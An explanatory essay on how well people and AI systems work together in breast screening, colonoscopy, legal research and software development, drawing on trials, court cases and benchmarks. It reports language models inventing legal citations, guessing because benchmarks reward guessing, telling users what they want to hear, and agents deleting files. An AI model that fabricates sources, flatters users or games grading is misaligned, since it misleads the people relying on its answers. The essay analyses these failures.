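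Hernström and colleagues accepted some of this risk in MASAI. They wanted the risk score to lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and look harder at high-risk ones. But if a scan with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads it, and she already has a reason to expect a normal scan. MASAI's overall results suggest that the benefits outweighed this drawback in Sweden. They might not with a less accurate program, or in a population where the program works less well.

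### Why adding a person may not help

A person and an AI system together will not necessarily do better than either alone, because a person who reviews the system's answers may change right ones to wrong ones as well as correct errors.

Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. A reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 errors but wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the right answers, which is 45. Together they get 895 right, slightly fewer than the system alone. If the system improves to 990 right, the same reviewer corrects 4 errors and wrongly overturns about 50 right answers, leaving about 945. The reviewer therefore has to be more selective about overturning answers as the system improves.

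Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. When the person was the stronger partner, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

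These averages are now mostly of historical interest. The experiments varied enormously, and most of them tested simple classifiers that predate today's language models.

Later studies have had mixed results. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians could use the language model GPT-4. The median scores were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but the physicians who used it clearly did not perform as well as it did alone.

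A 2025 study by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues had a better outcome. Across 2,133 medical cases and five language models, groups that combined physicians and models diagnosed more accurately than either did alone. The researchers merged diagnoses that the physicians and models had made separately, rather than having the physicians review the models' answers. This kept their errors more independent, and the researchers attributed the gain to physicians and models making different kinds of mistakes.

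In breast screening, human readers remove false alarms very well but also discard some of the AI's most valuable detections. Warren and colleagues took past mammograms from two London screening centres, replaced the second reader with Google's system, and had pairs of human readers arbitrate. They followed 45,602 women for 39 months, so they knew which women later developed cancer.

Before arbitration, the first radiologist or the AI had flagged 32.4 per cent of the cancers that would appear between screenings and 34 per cent of those that would be found at the next round. After arbitration, 8.8 and 8.1 per cent remained flagged. Based on the published rates, arbitration removed roughly 3,900 false alarms and about 117 correct flags.

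That may be a reasonable trade, since 3,900 needless recalls would cause a lot of anxiety and extra testing. The arbitrators also sometimes had reason to distrust the AI. Warren and colleagues examined 84 cancers that the AI had flagged and the arbitrators had dismissed. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, but in 24 it had marked only the cancer.

### The radiology experiment and its retelling

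In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested why doctors make poor use of good predictions. They asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved the radiologists' assessments, but seeing the predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than two-thirds of the radiologists.

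Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated the two as independent evidence even though both often reflected the same features of the image.

The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make. Suppose a radiologist starts out thinking disease and no disease equally likely, then sees a shadow that makes disease four times as likely as no disease. The AI also favours disease by four to one. If its evidence were independent of hers, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow, its result adds no new evidence and the probability is still 80 per cent.

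The economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika featured this experiment prominently in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, an article for The Atlantic in August 2025. They wrote that the radiologists' accuracy "declined" when they used the AI. But they quote a weaker statement from the paper, that access to the predictions "does not, on average, lead to higher performance". Accuracy can fall in some cases and rise in others without any overall decline.

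They also use the experiment to argue for AI that collaborates with doctors. They think this system failed partly because its designers built it to read scans as a radiologist would, without the histories and conversations that radiologists draw on. The histories did help, but Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid the two mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

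The two conclusions are compatible if better design can correct the mistakes, as Autor and Manyika hope, but the experiment did not show that it can.

### Automation tools and collaboration tools

Autor and Manyika divide tools into two kinds. Automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic transmissions, work without supervision and make the user's skill unnecessary. Collaboration tools, such as chainsaws and stethoscopes, help only someone who already has the skill. AI can be either kind, but they think it can't be both at once in the same task.

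An automation tool has to work almost perfectly, because nobody is standing by to correct it. If it needs an expert to step in when it fails, it has not done what automation is meant to do, and it may have left the expert less able to help. On Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, for example, the speed sensors iced over and the autopilot switched itself off as designed. The pilots were out of practice at flying by hand and faced at least nineteen warning and caution messages. They stalled a plane that was otherwise working, and it crashed.

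A head-up display, by contrast, projects the plane's speed and direction into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot flies. If it fails, the pilot is already at the controls and doesn't have to take over suddenly.

MASAI used AI for both automation and collaboration. The sorting was automated, since no radiologist reviewed the decision to give a mammogram only one reader. The marking was collaborative because a radiologist looked at the scan first and then judged the AI's marks. The distinction between automation and collaboration fits MASAI if it is applied to each task rather than to the product as a whole.

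Autor and Manyika's claim that a collaboration tool can be useful while far from infallible needs a qualification when the tool makes judgements. A stethoscope carries sounds to a doctor, who interprets them, but an AI's mark on a mammogram already contains a judgement that this spot is suspicious and, by omission, that the rest is not. In the eye-tracking experiment, readers did worse with the AI's prompts than without them on the cancers that it missed.

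Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more in screening than in general diagnosis because its output is easier to check. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan with a quick look at one spot, while checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it directly. It would explain why a less capable program can be more useful to a radiologist.

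### Do doctors lose the skill?

The best-known evidence that doctors get worse at working without AI after becoming used to it comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

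Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at colonoscopies that doctors did without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths. Nineteen experienced doctors performed them. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

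At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients. They found them in 39 fewer, or about two fewer per doctor, so a fairly small change in who came for an examination could explain much of the drop.

The main objection is that the study was observational. It compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or not. Margondai and colleagues report that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study did not give withdrawal times, the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between the patients and still found the association with AI, but they could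 adjust only for differences they had recorded.

Evidence is also mixed on how much the AI helps while it is switched on. It raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in one randomised trial and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent in another, but a later trial in more ordinary conditions found no benefit.

The Polish result is therefore better grounds for a proper test than for a conclusion. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. There is better evidence from aviation, where 2014 research found that automation left airline pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation and work out what had gone wrong.

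Even if the Polish drop is real, AI could still be worth using. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by about 9 percentage points when it is on, as in the second trial, and lowers it by 6 when it is off. A hospital would then find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than about 40 per cent of examinations. Patients would lose out when their doctor had to work without AI, perhaps because the system was down or the patient had gone to a clinic that couldn't afford it.

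MASAI cannot show whether working with AI makes radiologists worse at reading mammograms without it. The same sixteen people read mammograms for both groups, so they kept practising without AI throughout the trial, whereas radiologists in a programme that used AI for every woman would not get that practice. If working with AI had made their unaided reading worse, it would also have lowered the comparison group's results and made AI look better than it was. A programme could check for this by having radiologists read a random share of mammograms without AI and tracking how many cancers they miss.

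## Language models in legal research: answers that must be verified

A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists by typing the citation into a database, about as easily as a radiologist can check an AI's mark on a mammogram by looking at one spot. Yet in 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material.

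Hicks cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96 per cent of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work. Lawyers use language models mainly for speed. A lawyer describes a problem in ordinary words and a few minutes later has a memo citing relevant cases, which might otherwise have taken her a day. How much time she saves depends on how long it takes to check the memo.

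### How a model cites a case that does not exist

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. A citation in an American brief follows a fixed form that gives the names of the parties, a volume number, the series of law reports, a page, the court and the year. Training data contains so many citations that models learn this form very well.

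But a citation's form doesn't determine its numbers. Nobody could work out from the name *Smith v. Jones* that the case starts on page 412 of volume 87. A model that hasn't learned that fact still assigns probabilities to the next number, so it produces one. The result is a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false. It looks like a genuine citation because the model built it from the patterns of genuine ones.

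*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains statistically why language models make errors. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to a huge body of text. The paper proves that even if every statement in that text were true, the usual training method would produce a model that makes errors.

Their proof compares writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Apart from some usually small corrections, the model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in judging. If facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the model can't judge the ones it never saw, so it will also get them wrong when it writes.

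The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many are missing from it. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear only once, then right after pretraining, a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

Lawyers likewise cite a few leading cases constantly and most others rarely. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) offers some evidence that this affects how reliably language models cite the law. In their exam answers, the models hallucinated 66.9 per cent of their references to precedents, compared with 14.8 per cent of their references to statutes. The models are no longer the newest, but the gap is what one would expect if models learn often-repeated texts best.

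### Why grading rewards a guess

Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product, because a system that answered from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues think models guess instead partly because of how developers grade them.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model takes a test of 100 legal questions. It is sure to get 60 right, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25 per cent chance of being right.

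| | Answers "I don't know" 40 times | Guesses 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Score if each wrong answer costs 3 points | 60 | −20 |

If false answers aren't penalized, the model that guesses scores higher despite giving 30 of them. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

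They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty of 3 points in the table corresponds to a threshold of 75 per cent. (The paper gives the penalty for 75 per cent as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

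The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how much hallucination comes from grading. Newer models invent far fewer sources. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55 per cent of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations, though some other models still did. They also found that models hallucinated in specialised subjects less than before but had not stopped, and much of legal research is specialised.

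### What a legal database fixes

Legal research products try to solve the problem with retrieval. The software first searches a database of real court opinions for passages related to the question. It then gives the model the question and those passages, and the model writes an answer that cites them. The model can copy the volume and page numbers from the retrieved text instead of generating them from its weights.

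The search may still miss the most important case, or return one that a later court has overturned. The model may also misstate a case even when it has the text. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, distinguishes at least ten kinds of legal error. Besides invented sources, these include leaving out an exception to a rule and treating a lower-ranking source as a higher one.

The best-known test of commercial products is a 2025 Stanford study by Varun Magesh and colleagues. It found that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). At those rates, vendors could not promise answers free of hallucination, but the products have changed since the study.

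*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test built from 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. Each question led to a conversation in which the model had to cite sources for its claims. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* puts the model's rate without search at around 60 per cent.

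On the research questions, search cut references to nonexistent or wrong sources from 38.6 to 7 per cent. Claims that the cited source did not support fell proportionally less, from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent, and remained more than four times as common. Fan and colleagues made the test hard on purpose, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so 30 per cent is not an estimate of a current legal product's error rate. The gap between the two kinds of error will probably outlast these figures, because a model can find a real document and still misrepresent it.

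The legal AI company Harvey has tested models on whole briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes made unnecessary concessions, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Any of these mistakes can appear in a brief whose citations are genuine.

### Counting the cases that courts catch

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

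Most of them involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October and found 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The number involving lawyers was 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

Charlotin's worldwide figures suggest that the problem peaked early in 2026. He recorded 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a fall he attributes largely to better models and tools. Part of the fall may instead reflect delays in adding cases to the database. It grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but by then it had only 117 from the fourth quarter. At least 33 of the additions were therefore older decisions, and the counts for recent quarters may still rise.

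The database cannot show how often AI makes mistakes in legal work, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many errors went unnoticed. It probably also overrepresents the errors that are easiest to prove. A judge can quickly establish that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to find out that a lawyer has misdescribed it. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53 per cent were invented cases, 26 per cent were misrepresentations of real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations.

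In court, an opponent also has a reason to look for mistakes, a check that many other fields lack. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them.

### Fourteen invented cases in one brief

In June 2025, the defendant's lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a New York trademark case, filed an unchecked brief asking the court to dismiss the claim. Of the 60 cases it cited, 14 did not exist, and it attributed false quotations to others.

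Judge Katherine Failla ordered him to explain. His response contained another false citation, and while the matter was pending he submitted another brief that cited an invented case. He admitted under oath in August that he had relied on AI. He said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself.

In February 2026 Judge Failla found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a trial. In October the court ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), a law firm's account of the decisions, notes that Failla objected to the lawyer's repeated refusal to verify the results, not to the use of AI for research and writing.

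A reviewing model that cannot look anything up may accept an invented case for the same reason that the first model produced it. Because these errors are correlated, even three rounds of AI review may miss the invention. AI with access to a legal database is a much better checker. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which GPT-5, able to search databases and the web repeatedly, caught every non-existent citation. It caught 84 per cent of misrepresentations and 82.6 per cent of misquotations, so someone still has to read the cases.

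### What courts require of lawyers

Courts have mostly applied existing duties rather than created new ones. In *Schlichter v. Kennedy*, a California appeal court agreed with earlier rulings that lawyers must check every citation to confirm that the case exists and the citation is correct. The lawyer had combined the names of four real cases with references that did not match any case, and blamed clerical error. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's "Repeated Claims That the Spurious Citations Resulted from Clerical Errors"* (2025) reports that the court did not believe he had checked them. A search by volume and page would have found nothing, and a search by name would have found real cases that did not support his argument.

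Lawyers must verify an AI tool's answers even when the tool comes from a reputable provider. In *United States v. Farris* in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the federal appeal court said the risk remained even with tools from trusted providers. Vaquill also reports that another federal appeal court considered but rejected a rule requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 state rule that instead requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

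Lawyers have a duty to check what a case says as well as whether it exists. The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for misconduct that included citing four invented cases, and it also faulted her for misrepresenting seven real ones, as WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) reports.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

If a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour takes two minutes to look up each citation, checking sixty citations costs $600. With a penalty of about $38,900, checking is worthwhile under the earlier rule if there is more than a 1.5 per cent chance that the brief contains an invented case, even ignoring the client's loss.

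A very good model could still put a fake citation in a brief. If each citation has a 99.9 per cent chance of being genuine and errors are independent, a brief with 60 citations has about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one fake. If each has a 99 per cent chance, the risk rises to about 45 per cent. Lawyers should therefore look up every citation, even when they use models that rarely invent one.

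Reading the cases takes longer than looking them up, but the lawyer can still save time. Suppose a question would take eight hours to research by hand, and a tool returns ten cases. Looking them all up takes 20 minutes and reading each one takes another 20, so the lawyer spends three hours and 40 minutes.

The hardest error to detect is a relevant case that the tool left out, because the lawyer has to search for herself to find it. If that search takes five hours, the total rises to eight hours and 40 minutes, and the tool has saved no time, though it may have made the research more thorough.

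She could instead do a short search of her own and compare the results. Suppose she finds eight relevant cases, six of which the tool also found. If the tool finds three-quarters of all relevant cases, its ten cases imply a total of about 13. Together the two searches have found 12, so about one is probably missing. The estimate assumes that a case missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. If both searches miss an important opinion because of its unusual wording, the estimate will be too low, and she may not learn of the case until her opponent cites it.

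### Calibration

A lawyer who sees a tool's stated confidence needs to know how well calibrated the tool is. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with weather forecasts. It rains on about 70 per cent of the days when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain.

Suppose a research tool attaches 95 per cent confidence to 200 citations and 60 per cent to another 100. If it is calibrated, about 190 of the first group and 60 of the second will be right. The second group then contains 40 of the 50 errors, so a lawyer short of time knows to check that group first. If the tool had instead attached 95 per cent to all 300, it would have been overconfident, since only 83 per cent were right, and the scores would not have helped her find the errors.

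Calibration and accuracy can diverge during training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. These show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, and that a model calibrated this way must make some errors.

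Those measurements are from 2023. The agent reliability study found better calibration in larger models, but it is uncertain how well the newest models' confidence matches their accuracy on legal questions. A model's stated confidence can help a researcher decide which answers to check first, but it is not a good reason to skip checking.

Asking a model the same question several times sometimes reveals that it is guessing. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Inconsistent answers are a good warning sign, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

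### Reading an instrument

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a language model's answer is, and their accounts give different reasons for believing it. One option is to treat it like a thermometer reading. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, draws on the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who holds that a belief based on an instrument is justified only if the instrument is reliable in the situation and the user has some basis for assuming so, such as a record of good results or the word of someone who knows.

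Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, object that no instrument is perfectly reliable, since even atomic clocks drift slightly. Iizuka replies that someone who looks at a clock showing 1:55:06 believes only that it is about 1:55, and the clock is reliable enough for that belief.

This reply works for clocks but not for citations, because a clock that is one second off is still nearly right, while a citation that is one volume off leads to a different case or to nothing. On the instrument account, then, a lawyer may believe an answer if she knows the tool's error rate on similar questions and that rate is low enough for the purpose. A general reputation for accuracy would not be enough, nor would results for an earlier version of the tool.

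### Hearing from a witness

An answer in fluent English feels more like something a person has told us. Philosophers call knowledge gained by being told things testimony. Most of them think testifying requires an intention to communicate, and some think it also requires belief or responsibility, so on these views a machine would not qualify.

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements "fake testimony", but she thinks a traveller who discovers that a machine is announcing the departure times still has good reason to believe them, because the machine passes on what people know. An invented case does not meet this standard, since nobody knew of a ruling that no court made, but an answer that accurately reports a retrieved opinion may.

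Freiman and Miller prefer the term "quasi-testimony", which allows that machines can make something like assertions while remaining different from people. In 2020 they said that machine assertion was not playful or imaginative and that it followed a script in a limited context, but neither description fits a modern language model. They also said that machines make different kinds of errors from people and that a human witness has a moral standing that a machine lacks, and these two differences hold up better.

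Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests leaving the definition of testimony alone and treating AI *as if* it were a human witness when that helps answer a question. For example, a lawyer might ask whether she would accept the AI's claim from a new colleague with the same record. The comparison has to allow for differences, such as the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. If the claim is wrong, the lawyer who signs the brief is responsible for it, much as a company may be responsible for what its chatbot says.

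An unreliable source can be useful if the listener can filter out its falsehoods. In Iizuka's example, 60 per cent of a model's statements are true, and the user correctly judges 90 per cent of the true ones and 90 per cent of the false ones. Out of every 100 statements, she accepts 54 true and 4 false, so about 93 per cent of what she believes is true. But Iizuka warns that people may not be good at spotting a machine's falsehoods. If the user does no better than chance, only 60 per cent of what she believes is true. A lawyer who judges citations by how they look is in roughly this position, because fake ones have the right form, and looking them up is a far better filter.

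### Reaching what other people wrote

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans proposed a third account in *Science* in 2025, arguing that large models are best understood as cultural and social technologies rather than intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that many others have gathered. On this view, someone who consults a language model is drawing on a reorganised and condensed form of what other people have written.

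Treating a language model as a way to reach other people's writing suits legal research, because a statement about precedent is true only if some court made the ruling. It implies that a lawyer should believe an answer when she can trace it to an opinion that supports it. But this view describes the model only when it works. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model could learn from only true statements and still produce false ones, so an answer may state something no one wrote.

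### How the user takes the answer

Iizuka proposes that philosophers classify beliefs formed from a model's output by how the user takes that output, rather than by whether the model is an instrument or a witness. A user who accepts the output at face value treats the model as a witness, while one who interprets it, as we do with a clock we know runs five minutes fast, treats it as an instrument.

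Suppose two lawyers read a model's answer that *Smith v. Jones* made landlords liable for broken stairs. One believes it and cites the case. The other concludes only that courts have probably considered whether landlords are liable for broken stairs, and searches for the rulings. The second lawyer's belief may be justified even if the model often gets case names wrong, because she has not relied on the name.

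The proposal explains how the same tool can be safe for one person and dangerous for another, but it requires users to know how the model tends to go wrong so that they can interpret its answers correctly. People who represent themselves in court often don't know this, and they account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database.

It also offers little help with omissions, since a user cannot interpret text that is missing. When a colleague says she has found every relevant case, a lawyer can ask where she looked and hold her to the answer, but if a model produces the same assurance, the lawyer still has to do a search.

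## Coding agents: fast output and uneven reliability

Programmers can check whether a program works by running it, which lawyers can't do with a brief. Most software projects come with tests, small programs that check whether other code gives the expected results. These tests often finish within minutes, and an AI system can run them itself. Coding is therefore where a language model has the best chance of adding speed without losing reliability.

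### From request to finished change

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it work on a project's files. Claude Code and Cursor are widely used examples. The model only produces text. The software runs the commands in that text and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next command.

Suppose a booking site shows customers in Tokyo the wrong date, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The work typically goes like this:

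1. The agent searches the project for code that handles dates and reads the relevant files.
2. It settles on a plan, such as converting every time to the customer's time zone before displaying it.
3. It edits the files.
4. It runs the tests. If one fails, the error message becomes part of the model's input and the agent tries again, sometimes dozens of times.
5. It submits a pull request, which is a proposal to add a set of changes to the shared code.
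6. Colleagues or other programs review the pull request. Someone merges it into the shared code, and the company later releases the new version to customers.

The developer chose the goal here and the agent chose the steps. Older autocomplete tools only suggested the next few lines.

Passing tests show only that the code does what the tests check. If no test covers a booking that crosses midnight, the change can pass every test and still be wrong. An agent that writes both the code and the tests may put the same misunderstanding into both.

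### How much output grew

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools, so this was close to a best case. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

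Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Other things changed at the company over those months, so AI does not account for the whole rise. To isolate its effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

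Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools. Two other methods gave average effects of adoption of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Developers do not seem to have gamed this target much by splitting one pull request into two, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and roughly doubled after nine months.

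Adoption raised output most in newer projects, by 44 per cent in repositories (project archives) created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. This difference may help to explain an earlier experiment, cited by He and colleagues, in which experienced open-source developers working on mature projects were 19 per cent slower with the AI tools of early 2025.

The speed also cost money. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and its spending on the tool per pull request rose more than tenfold.

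A pull request is only a proposal to change some code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also looked at later stages of software development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Commits, which are saved sets of edits, rose by 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones. But according to MIT Sloan, this increase of up to 180 per cent led to only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. More new apps reached the app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

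### Where the work piles up

AI does little to speed up deciding what to build or delivering it, which by Narayanan's estimate made up about two-thirds of software engineering.

Suppose a release takes 30 days, 10 of them spent on coding. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, the release takes a little over 23 days, and the team can produce 29 per cent more releases. If the coding took no time at all, the release would still take 20 days, so the team could produce at most 50 per cent more. Under these assumptions, a very large gain in coding speed would lead to a rise in releases of about 30 per cent.

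Demirer and colleagues express the same idea as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI effort can replace human effort. They estimate it at 0.25, where zero would mean that AI effort can't replace human effort at all. In the standard economic formula, if human and AI effort start out equally important, doubling AI effort would then raise output by about 21 per cent. Unless people also did more, no amount of extra AI effort could raise output by more than 26 per cent.

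In code review, He and colleagues saw this happen at their company. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. People continued to approve about half without comment. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

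These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the share with no human reviewer rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total tripled, the number with no human reviewer rose about ninefold.

The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are coarse. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody on the team understands may cause trouble only when someone has to change it.

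Review is also patchy in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Projects approved such contributions from relative outsiders faster, and with less scrutiny, than contributions from core members.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from AI developers and related organisations. About 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI had a human reviewer other than the author, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few very active accounts. The review rate for "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group, fell below 30 per cent, but it had been only about 50 per cent before coding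 agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between this group and others.

### What 70 per cent accuracy can mean

How much review an agent needs depends on whether it always fails at the same tasks or fails at random. An accuracy figure doesn't show which. In his keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan gave the example of an agent with 70 per cent accuracy and said he had found no agent benchmark that made the distinction.

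Suppose we pick a task at random and run each kind of agent on it five times:

| | Same tasks always succeed | Each attempt has a 70 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on the first run | 70% | 70% |
| Succeeds on all five runs | 70% | 17% |
| Succeeds at least once in five | 70% | 99.8% |

The 17 per cent is 0.7⁵, and Narayanan calls the second agent pretty useless for deployment.

The last row complicates this for coding. If a project's tests reliably distinguish correct changes from incorrect ones, a developer can run the second agent five times and keep a version that passes. She will almost always get one, whereas the first agent will never solve the other 30 per cent of tasks. The inconsistent agent can therefore be more useful, provided that checking is easy and dependable. Where the tests are poor, she gets five different answers and can't tell which is right.

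### The four parts of reliability

The research behind the keynote, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrows its categories from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people:

- **Consistency** is whether the agent gets the same outcome each time. If it succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five give 0.36. The researchers also compare the steps that the agent takes and the resources it uses.
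- **Robustness** is how well accuracy holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80 to 60 per cent after rewording scores 0.75.
- **Predictability**, which Narayanan's talk calls calibration, is whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success. It includes the ability to tell its successes from its failures.
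- **Operational safety** is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. Two agents may each complete 80 per cent of their tasks, but one misfiles a folder when it fails and the other deletes documents for good.

The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster.

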